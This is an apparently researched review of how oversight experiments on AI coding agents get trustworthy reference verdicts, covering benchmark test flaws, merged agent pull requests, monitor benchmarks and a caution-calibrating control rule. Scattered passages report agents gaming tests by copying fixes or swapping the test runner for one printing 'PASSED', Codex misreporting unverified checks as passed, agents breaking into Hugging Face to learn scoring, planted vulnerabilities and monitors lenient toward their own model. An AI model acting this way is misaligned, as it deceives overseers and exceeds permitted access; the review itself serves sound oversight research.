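METR assumed that a patch that fails the tests isn't mergeable. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

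One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types of variables. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the human developer happened to create but which is not in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails immediately. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

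The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, flawed tasks would make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10% and more than four times METR's figure. But METR's sample was small and not random, and even a random sample with 1 case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. METR also counted valid patches that agents actually wrote, whereas OpenAI counted tasks with tests that could reject a valid patch, and an agent whose patches are wrong will rarely expose an unfair test.

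Unfair tests therefore cause a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that reject every correct solution. An agent that can solve half of all tasks scores 45%, and unfair tests cause 5 of its 55 failures per 100 tasks. An agent that can solve 95% of them scores 85.5%, and unfair tests cause about two thirds of its failures. METR's assumption was probably reasonable for most of the models it studied, but would be a poor one for the best models now.

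Some agents pass unfair tests because they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require an "edit_only" parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got its own models and those of two other companies to reproduce human fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks with longer solutions.

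The successor had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. Some flaws can make correct solutions fail, while others can let incomplete ones pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little.

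### Repairing the answer key

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the same 731 tasks. They used AI agents to flag suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That percentage overstates how often the original verdicts were wrong, because 223 of the repairs only changed files used in grading, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. But in 141 tasks, the main problem was a requirement missing from the instructions. In one, agents followed the instructions and reported a program's name as "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". In another task, a function that always returned "false" could pass because the tests covered only error cases.

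To check a corrected instruction, the team gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix. They released the correction only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Oversight experiments could use the same check to catch many unfair tests before an AI or an overseer takes part. A single engineer may happen to make the same choice as the original developer, so several independent solutions would be better.

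Dan and colleagues also found that agents could get around the tests. One frontier model copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when the researchers blocked access to the site. In the original set-up, an agent could also get a full score without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED". The researchers now cut off the internet while the agent works and test its patch on a clean copy of the project.

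Fair tests are possible with enough screening. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), four reviewers checked 50 bugs sampled from a screened collection. At least three reviewers agreed for every bug that the tests would accept any reasonable fix, and all four agreed for 47 of the bugs.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so only about four of its patches were faulty by this standard. Experimenters can't learn much about overseers from four faults, so they would need patches from weaker models, planted defects or a stricter reference verdict.

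### Choosing between tests and maintainers

Tests measure how code behaves on a list of inputs, while a maintainer judges whether a change is fit for a particular project, including whether other people can understand and modify it later. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists faults that a test-passing patch can still have, such as duplicated logic and fragile assumptions. Maintainers also miss problems, so a merge doesn't prove that a change works as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that were meant to make software faster and found that 9 brought no significant gain or made it slower.

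An experiment can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it uses the tests' verdict or the maintainers' as its reference. Suppose that 58 of 100 AI patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 23 of those 58, which are roughly the proportions METR found. The table shows how often three imaginary overseers would agree with each verdict.

| What the overseer does | Agreement with tests | Agreement with maintainers |
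|---|---|---|
| Approves every patch that passes the tests | 100% | 65% |
| Makes the same decisions as the maintainers | 65% | 100% |
| Rejects everything | 42% | 77% |

An overseer with a maintainer's judgement gets a mediocre score when graded against the tests, because 35 well-founded rejections count as mistakes. An overseer who rejects everything scores higher than one who relies on the tests when both are graded against the maintainers' decisions. Experimenters therefore need to report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately here too.

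Hidden tests are the better reference verdict for experiments on whether an overseer can tell that code works, provided that someone has checked the tests for unfair requirements and gaps. The overseer must not see them, or the experiment will measure only whether the overseer can read a test result. Experiments on whether an overseer can decide what a project should accept need verdicts from maintainers. At least two maintainers should judge each patch, with their usual automated checks available and with previously accepted human patches mixed in to show how consistent the maintainers are.

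Some patches pass the tests, but a maintainer judges that they don't work. These patches are especially useful for oversight research because they contain faults that the automated tests missed. The experimenter can ask the maintainer to write a new test that demonstrates the fault. If the AI's patch fails that test and a sound human fix passes it, the objection no longer depends on one person's opinion.

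Some other requirements can be turned into tests in the same way. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests whether code works and, separately, whether it meets the further demands that maintainers made in code review, across 303 tasks from 75 projects. Complaints that code is hard to read or badly organised are much harder to turn into tests, so experimenters still depend on how far maintainers agree about them.

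## What records of merged AI code show

METR had to recruit maintainers for its blinded review, but maintainers already accept or reject AI-written code every day, and GitHub keeps a public record of their decisions. AIDev, a widely used dataset, held 2.7 million pull requests from coding agents by October 2025. These records would give experimenters more reference verdicts than they could use if merged code were reliably good and rejected code reliably bad.

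### Re-running merged and rejected changes

Changes meant to speed up software are convenient for checking this because anyone can time the code before and after. *Merged, Not Measured* identifies 1,262 such pull requests by six agents in AIDev. Of the 1,105 that had closed, 57% were merged. The researchers re-ran some merged and some rejected changes, but chose and tested the two groups differently.

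| | Merged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose them | Changed a test and were practical to run in isolation | Reported a speed measurement |
| Runs of each version | 12 at each of three workload sizes | 3 at one size |
| Standard for success | At least 5% faster, and consistent with any number claimed | At least half the claimed improvement, or 1.2 times as fast if no number was claimed |
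| Met the standard | 18 of 30 | 6 of 23 |
| Partly met it | 3 | 4 |
| Did not meet it | 9 | 13 |

The paper rightly warns against comparing the success rates of the merged group (60%) and the rejected group (26%), so the gap is not good evidence that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. The two groups were judged by different standards, and an AI agent had to make up the workload for 16 of the 23 rejected changes. The groups are also small. Even if they were random samples, the true rates could be anywhere from about 42% to 75% for merged changes and 13% to 46% for rejected ones.

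In 14 of the 30 merged pull requests, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs that the tests didn't cover, and the description didn't mention the difference. One change to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

Maintainers' decisions do seem to depend partly on the code, though. The researchers showed Claude Opus 40 pairs of changes and asked which one in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project, and Claude wasn't told which was which. It picked the merged one 33 times, and often objected that the other added unnecessary machinery. This may overstate the link, because some merged code had already improved during review and Claude may have seen the public outcomes in training.

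### What else affects a merge

A project's history with agents predicted its decisions better than anything the researchers measured about the code. Projects that had never received a pull request from a particular agent merged 37% of its performance fixes, while those that had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests merged 70%. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, compared with 84% for projects that had merged over 90%. These differences may arise because agents do better work in some projects. Even so, an overseer who rejected every fix in projects that had never received a pull request from the agent, and approved every fix elsewhere, would match about 66% of the decisions without reading any code, compared with 60% for one who approved everything.

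The person who merges AI code is often the one who asked for it. People running Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually open the pull request under their own account, and they merged 81% to 95% of the merged pull requests themselves. About two thirds of these self-merges took less than an hour, and almost none of those have a written comment. One project owner took four minutes to merge a 19-line change that was supposed to save a spectrogram's data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. The code never filled in the field it checked, so it still recalculated the data every time.

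According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over half to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the figure for pull requests written by people. But in the popular projects covered by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 59% of the agent pull requests that had a review were reviewed only by agents, and 10% only by people. Maintainers may read code without leaving a comment, so these records probably understate how much of it people read.

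Rejections are also hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. Among rejected performance fixes, 61% had no stated reason, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%. Some rejections aren't human decisions, because the agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. Merged code can also be partly a person's work. In 15% of the 364 merged pull requests Peralta and colleagues inspected, a reviewer had asked for revisions or changed the code directly.

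### The label "AI-written"

Reviewers say they don't reject code just because an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who said their willingness to review such code was conditional. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fits the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. These conditions are sensible, but they are self-reported, and reviewers may not apply them when many pull requests are waiting.

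In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

The developer also had colleagues to ask and permission to merge, so this doesn't prove prejudice against AI. Across five projects including crewAI, 80% of people's pull requests were merged, compared with 41% of agents'. Much of that gap came from people merging their own work without approval. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates were 35% for people and 39% for agents. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the sample. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 83% for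 people and 77% for agents in a broader set of projects.

Some maintainers reject code for looking AI-written. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a word for low-quality AI output. It found 1,786, in 76 projects. Fewer than 1% were merged, as expected, since maintainers usually apply the label to work they don't want.

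Maintainers cited an incorrect fix as the reason for rejection in 64 cases and a failed build in 42. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439, about a quarter, they gave no reason. Two projects supplied 42% of the sample and most of the unexplained cases, so these proportions aren't typical of open-source software. Many of the unexplained rejections may well have been correct, but an experimenter can't use them to mark an overseer wrong for approving the code.

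Only 14% of the authors disclosed at the start that they used AI. Records of "human" code therefore probably include some AI work, and comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than they look. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) treats "silent" and disclosed agent pull requests as separate groups in its comparisons. METR could hide who wrote the code from its maintainers, but nobody can do that for decisions already made in public.

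### AI reviewers in everyday use

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects before and after AI reviewers joined. Decisions became faster in two of the three groups of projects. In the group that adopted AI agents most quickly, the average decision time fell by 4.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 10.4. The real gain may be smaller, because agents tended to review longer changes, and dividing by length makes decisions on those look faster.

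The study measures quality by six warning signs in the review process, such as a decision that takes more than two days or a change of over 500 lines. These signs were more common when AI took part, mainly because of "review buddies", where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs one AI tool on every pull request will trigger this sign automatically. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made reviews worse, and it can't show that AI made them better, because none of the six signs is a count of faults.

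In most reviews that an AI agent started, the agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. The record doesn't show whether the agent saved that person some pointless work or the person deferred to the agent, as people often did in the experiments on overseers.

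An AI reviewer checks every pull request at OpenAI. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole project and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive, and that developers change their code after 52.7% of comments.

Both figures cover the comments the reviewer makes but not the faults it misses. Suppose a batch of code contains 40 faults. A cautious reviewer makes 20 comments, 16 of them correct, and a bolder one makes 50, 32 of them correct. If developers approve exactly the correct comments, the cautious reviewer gets 80% approval and the bolder one 64%, although the bolder one finds twice as many faults. OpenAI chose caution because developers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms. That is reasonable for a product, but it makes approval a poor measure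 of oversight.

Developers' reactions may not be accurate either. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments found them hard to judge when the code wasn't their own. Trębacz had more than once dismissed a comment on familiar code, then discovered after an hour's work that it was right.

The team did test how many known faults the reviewer finds, but used only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had pointed out and people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out anything that both had overlooked. This matters because the same model writes and reviews much of the code. Authors acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones, and Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about equally well on both. A fault that the model can't detect when writing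 or reviewing produces no comment, so it affects neither figure.

The most relevant claim in the post is that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but the post gives no numbers or comparison group. OpenAI could test the claim by switching the reviewer off for a random sample of low-risk pull requests and comparing how many faults people later confirm in each group.

### What happens after the merge

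Events after a merge are attractive evidence because they don't depend on what the maintainer thought at the time, but researchers have to decide which events count.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. In 22.9% of cases, a later bug fix changed one of the same files. The researchers then used human annotators and an AI judge to check whether each fix corrected something the original change had introduced, and the figure dropped to 4.5%. In the same projects and period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

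*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. Both studies used AIDev but ranked the agents very differently.

| Who opened the pull request | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
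| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex looks the most reliable when measured by reverts and the least reliable when measured by fixes. Both could be true, since a team that reverts a change no longer needs to fix it. The samples also differ, and the fix rate for Claude Code comes from only 63 pull requests. Some of the conflict may also come from the method. Kraishan searched the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, which misses reverts not mentioned in the messages and might count reverts of other people's changes to that file.

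Other researchers measure how long code survives before someone changes it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, using 88 combinations of nine choices that researchers make in such studies. For agents that work under close human direction, mostly Copilot, AI code lasted longer than human code in almost every combination, though the size of the difference varied.

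The result for Devin depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together. When the researchers accounted for that, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed this difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared code only within the same project, none did.

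Small details in how data are filtered and sorted can matter as much as the statistics. About a third of the human lines, but under 4% of the agents', were in folders of copied or automatically generated code, which projects tend to replace all at once. Someone later changed 30% of the human lines when those folders were excluded, and 50% when they were included. In an earlier analysis, a program that sorted commits by keyword treated "auth" as a sign of preventive work. It also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits, so agents' code appeared to need far more preventive work than it did.

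Even if survival could be measured perfectly, it would be an unreliable reference verdict on code quality. Developers change good code to add features, and bad code can last for years in a file that nobody uses. Rejected code has no later history, so none of these signals can show that a maintainer turned down good code.

The records may be more useful as a source of faults. The bugs used to test CriticGPT didn't include natural mistakes that people had overlooked, and the 203 merged agent pull requests with a verified fix come close to filling that gap. An experimenter could show an overseer the original change and use the later fix to check whether the overseer found the fault. About one in ten of the matches between a change and its fix is probably wrong, and in some cases nobody may have reviewed the original change, so the experimenter would need to check each case first. The experiment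 would also need sound changes for comparison, and 30 days without a fix doesn't show that a change is sound.

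## Agent environments where the true outcome is known

Experimenters who build the agent's environment themselves can determine an episode's true outcome before any overseer sees it and without asking an expert afterwards, unlike researchers who rely on public records of merged code.

The simplest way to determine the true outcome is to compare the final state of the environment with a target state. In τ-bench (2024), an early example, an agent helps a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and can look up and change orders or bookings. Afterwards, a program compares the company's database with the one the right actions would have produced. This works because a request such as exchanging a pair of shoes has one right result, but an open-ended task has many, so experimenters need other sources of truth. They can plant a defect in finished work, delete a requirement from the instructions,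 or use what a real user said later.

### Planted changes, deleted requirements and later complaints

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses all three in a benchmark called AgentMonBench. The overseers, called monitors, are language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. A monitor has to point out decisions that a user should check and cite the evidence for them.

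For the first part, the researchers took 100 software projects with detailed documentation and had an AI model plant five changes in each. Each change makes the code do something plausible that contradicts the documentation. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches to the right answer might also accept answers with a similar meaning, so readers would misinterpret its scores.

Each of the 500 changes had to meet two conditions. The project's existing tests had to pass before and after the change, which shows that those tests don't detect it. A new test, written for that one behaviour, had to pass before the change and fail after it, which shows that the change alters what the code does. Since five changes are in the same project, one of them could also make a test written for another fail, so the researchers ran each new test on four versions of the project.

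| Version of the project | Required result of the new test for change 1 |
|---|---|
| No changes | Pass |
| Change 1 only | Fail |
| The other four changes | Pass |
| All five changes | Fail |

A test that shows the fault is firmer evidence than a maintainer's opinion, because anyone can run it. People then reviewed the written explanations of the changes, and two reviewers agreed on 468 of the 500.

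In the second part, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documentation of 100 projects without changing the code. The monitor has to notice behaviour that the code implements but the document no longer specifies, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions that could reverse a ranking of models. The weakness is that any large project has other undocumented behaviour, so a monitor loses points for reporting a real gap that the researchers didn't create. An overseer is penalised in much the same way when the answer key is one reviewer's list of faults.

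The third part is 100 real conversations between developers and coding agents in which the developer objected to something. The researchers cut each conversation off just before the objection, and the monitor has to identify the decision that prompted it. In the paper's example, the agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

An objection is good evidence that a decision mattered to the user, but weaker evidence that the agent was wrong, because some of these users were revising their own requirements. The answer key also needed human judgement. An AI model drafted each description of the decision and chose the evidence for it, then reviewers reworded all 100 descriptions and changed the evidence in 36 cases. They also discarded conversations with a second decision worth checking, which makes scoring easier, but many real conversations presumably have more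 than one.

### Monitors with and without an evidence graph

For a planted change, the monitor names the file, function and lines. It gets credit only if the file and function are exactly right, and the amount depends on how well its lines overlap with the true ones. The location score is the average over the five changes, with missed changes counted as zero.

For deleted requirements, two language models compare the monitor's findings with the deleted text and give 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match. The score combines precision (total credit divided by the number of findings) and recall (total credit divided by the number of deletions):

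F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a monitor reports eight gaps and three of them fully match three of the five deletions, it has a precision of 0.375, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.46. For the conversations, the same two models give a score of 1 if the monitor describes the same decision as the key, its consequence and what the user should confirm, and 0.5 for a partial match.

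Each monitor did the work twice, once by searching and reading the original material and once with an *evidence graph*, a map of small pieces of the material and the links between them. A program that doesn't use AI builds the graph. It splits code into single statements, and conversations into paragraphs and tool calls with their results. It records where each piece came from, then groups the pieces into behaviours. In code, a behaviour is a result, such as a returned value or an error, together with the conditions and operations that lead to it. In a conversation, it is a user's demand together with the agent's actions and replies.

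The program then groups behaviours by function or task and adds links, for instance where one function calls another or passes data to it. When a monitor inspects a project, the program ranks the files by how closely they match the documentation, and the monitor chooses which to open. It sees the functions that the documentation mentions and everything one link away from them, next to the relevant passages, but still has to decide what is wrong.

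The table shows scores without the graph and then with it for six of the eight monitors.

| Monitor | Planted changes (location) | Deleted requirements (F1) | Decisions users objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
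| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph helped most with planted changes, where all eight monitors improved. Some of the smaller gains elsewhere could be chance, since each part has only 100 cases and the paper gives no error margins. The scores probably understate what these models can do, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ran at a low reasoning setting and the others ran with reasoning switched off. This difference in settings may also explain why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did best on planted changes.

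Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three monitors that had the graph. By one judge's count, GLM-5.3 failed to locate 111 of the 500 planted changes, including 77 where it had the relevant code in view. In the conversations, every failure happened with the key evidence in view. As in the Codenames experiments, pointing to the right place didn't prevent misjudgement.

In the main test, the researchers also told monitors that each project contained exactly five changes and that each conversation contained a decision worth raising. Real overseers don't have such guarantees, just as they don't have the options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test for each part, with 50 cases that deserved a warning and 50 that didn't. On the conversations, Luna without the graph raised a warning in 90% of the cases that deserved one and 88% of those that didn't, so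 its warnings barely distinguished the two kinds of case. For GLM-5.3 with the graph, the rates were 54% and 16%. If one conversation in ten deserved a warning, only about 27% of GLM-5.3's warnings would be justified.

### Simulated workdays

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a job for one simulated day at a company where other language models play its colleagues. The 100 tasks carry 566 checks, each on one thing the agent must do or must not do. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who must rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent must not offer the show's advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager agrees.

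The researchers control this world closely enough to know what happened in it. Each agent turn advances the simulated clock by 30 seconds, so a slow model faces the same deadlines as a fast one. Colleagues act only when the agent contacts them or a script triggers them, and a run doesn't count if the scripted events went wrong. Before using a task, the researchers had to produce a reference workday that passed every check and about seven deliberately bad ones, each of which had to fail the checks meant to catch it. The 690 bad workdays contain planted defects in an agent's conduct, and experimenters could show them to overseers unchanged.

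A language model grades each run from the record of messages, files and calendars. The record shows when an email was sent, but whether sending it was a mistake depends on the researchers' rules. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with what they had been given, but 61.3% of the checks on keeping confidences and treating people fairly that depended on their relationships with others. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, got everything right at least once in three attempts on 84% of tasks, but all three times on only 50%, so one success is weak evidence that an agent will do the same task well again.

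Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's role for 254 workdays to see whether the rules were reasonable. In the main comparison, 21 people did eight tasks, about half of them with an AI assistant based on GPT-6 Astra.

| Who did the eight tasks | Checks met | Workdays with every check met |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
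| GPT-6 Astra alone, highest effort | 70.0% | 8.6% |

People with the assistant passed fewer checks than the model alone but got the whole day right more often. This is encouraging for human oversight, but the researchers had chosen tasks on which models mostly fail through poor judgement, which favours people. Participants were also at a disadvantage because the company was new to them, the clock ran eight times faster than real time, and the assistant couldn't open documents or spreadsheets. Across the whole study, participants overestimated their scores by an average of 27 points, and their estimates were unrelated to how well they had done.

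Participants explained 286 of the checks they missed, and said that they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own job. Their most common explanation for a miss was that they had in fact done what the check required. The study team compared 79 such claims with the record of each person's actions:

| Finding | Claims |
|---|---|
| The AI judge was right | 43 |
| The judge was partly right, for example because the person acted late or told the wrong colleague | 30 |
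| The judge was wrong | 2 |
| The check was unfair to someone following their instructions | 4 |

Three of the four unfair checks came from one task, in which a simulated superior orders the act that the check forbids and then approves it. Correcting all six errors would add only 0.7 points to the share of checks that the participants met.

This supports the failures that the judge recorded, but it doesn't show whether the passes were correct, because people have no reason to dispute a pass. In a separate review, two human reviewers agreed after discussion that 8 of 73 agent workdays the judge had passed were failures. An audit should therefore include a sample of passes as well as the disputed verdicts.

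The researchers also ran what amounts to an oversight experiment, in which five models read the full transcripts of 446 workdays and judged whether the agent had handled each day well. Of these days, 232 had failed at least one check. The models saw the information available to the agent at the start of the day but not the checks. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed days. The fifth, GPT-6.2 Astra, flagged 69% of them, but also 30% of the days that had passed.

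A model that shares the agent's view of what is acceptable is a poor overseer even when it reads everything. Most of the missed faults were clearly visible. The models gave 30 verdicts on two workdays in which the agent made the advertiser an unapproved offer, and all 30 were favourable. In 19 of them, the model mentioned the offer in its stated reason and approved of it. Three of the five models were also noticeably more lenient towards failures when the agent ran on the same model as they did.

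### Oversight with a guaranteed error rate

Planted defects also allow a test of methods that promise to keep mistakes below a chosen rate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a rule for choosing between actions that an agent suggests. One option is always a *baseline*, a cautious action such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every option, and an option's penalty is the total distance between its scores and the baseline's. The rule picks the action with the highest value of

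usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ sets the level of caution. After each action, someone reports whether it was harmful (loss = 1) or harmless (loss = 0), and λ changes:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the acceptable share of harmful actions and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is harmful. If more are harmful, λ rises until the penalty outweighs any advantage over the baseline. The agent then takes only the baseline action, which stops the harm.

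The guarantee follows from this. Let λ* be the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline. Because harm stops there, λ can never rise more than one step above λ*, which limits how many harmful actions can occur beyond the target. Starting from λ = 0, after n actions:

share of harmful actions ≤ α + (λ*/η + 1)/n

If λ* were 3, the number of harmful actions could exceed the target by up to 11. That would add 3.7 percentage points over 300 actions, but only 0.1 over 10,000.

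Overman and Bayati tested the rule on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, one each with a small, medium and large turn limit. For about half the issues, the researchers secretly instructed it to hide a security vulnerability in the patch with the large limit. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read each patch alongside four randomly chosen files from the project and scored it. The patch with the small limit served as the baseline.

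| How the patch was chosen | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small-allowance patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Rule with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Rule with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Rule with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the large-allowance patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule stayed close to its targets or below them, but it added little useful work. With the 5% target, it solved seven more issues than the baseline and let through 15 vulnerabilities. Someone with no overseers could have done nearly as well by using the large-allowance patch for one in 11 issues, chosen at random, and the small-allowance patch for the rest. This would also let through about 5% and solve about 13.5% of issues, so the ten overseers added less than a percentage point. With the 25% target, they added about 1.2 points by the same comparison.

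Oversight seems to have helped more in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. In one game, the agent without oversight had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With oversight and a 15% target, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5. These averages come from only ten runs each, and a language model counted the violations.

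The guarantee holds even with poor overseers, as long as their scores differ at least slightly between the baseline and every other action. Poor scores reduce useful work, not safety. The other assumptions are more demanding. The baseline must be harmless in every situation, which isn't true of doing nothing when a patient needs treatment. Someone must also find out whether each action was harmful. The rule tolerates a limited delay, or random errors that cancel out, but a vulnerability that nobody ever finds counts as harmless and makes the rule less cautious. In the experiment, the researchers could report every vulnerability because they had requested each one themselves.

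Finally, the guarantee covers the average rate of harm over many actions, so one disaster in a thousand actions would still meet a 5% target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for those separately.

### Natural faults, damage along the way and tampering

An overseer who finds planted defects may still miss natural ones, as the detector trained on sabotaged code did. Each planted change in AgentMonBench is a small edit to one documented behaviour, but a natural fault can come from a misunderstanding that affects several files and the tests.

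The monitors' scores hint at this problem. Without the graph, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the best of the eight at locating planted changes, but they ranked only fourth and fifth, behind all three GPT-5.6 models, at identifying the decisions that real users objected to. The evidence is weak because one task involves reading code and the other reading conversations. A better experiment would mix planted and natural faults in the same kind of work and report the two detection rates separately.

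A check of the final state can also miss harm done along the way. In one run of the television task, the agent later told the advertiser that no replacement date had been confirmed, but the advertiser had already read the offer. CoworkerBench detects this because it records every message. A program that compared only the final schedule with a target would miss it, since the schedule could still be perfect.

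Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a task that included checking a live connection to an outside service. Codex reported that all four checks had passed, but the checks had used a stored response and never contacted the service. When the researchers added a review step based on the evidence graph, Codex noticed this and said that the connection remained unverified. They ran five such cases, once with the review step and once without, which is enough to show that the problem occurs but too few to measure reliably how much the review step helps.

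*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the work gets longer. One response is to have a known correct answer at many points along the way. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 68 data-analysis sessions containing 2,225 requests, and each request comes with reference code that produces the correct answer. A language model compares the agent's answers with the reference answers, and its verdicts matched a person's 93% of the time in a blind check.

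The accuracy of models from early 2026 fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session. Part of the fall is due to the design, in which later requests build on earlier results, so one early mistake can spoil many answers. This dependence would also suit an oversight experiment in which an overseer could read the session and name the first wrong step, and the reference code would show whether they were right.

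All of these designs assume that the agent can't reach the scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports that agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

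OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Because the test is modelled on a known incident, this improvement is weaker evidence about forms of tampering that nobody has seen yet.

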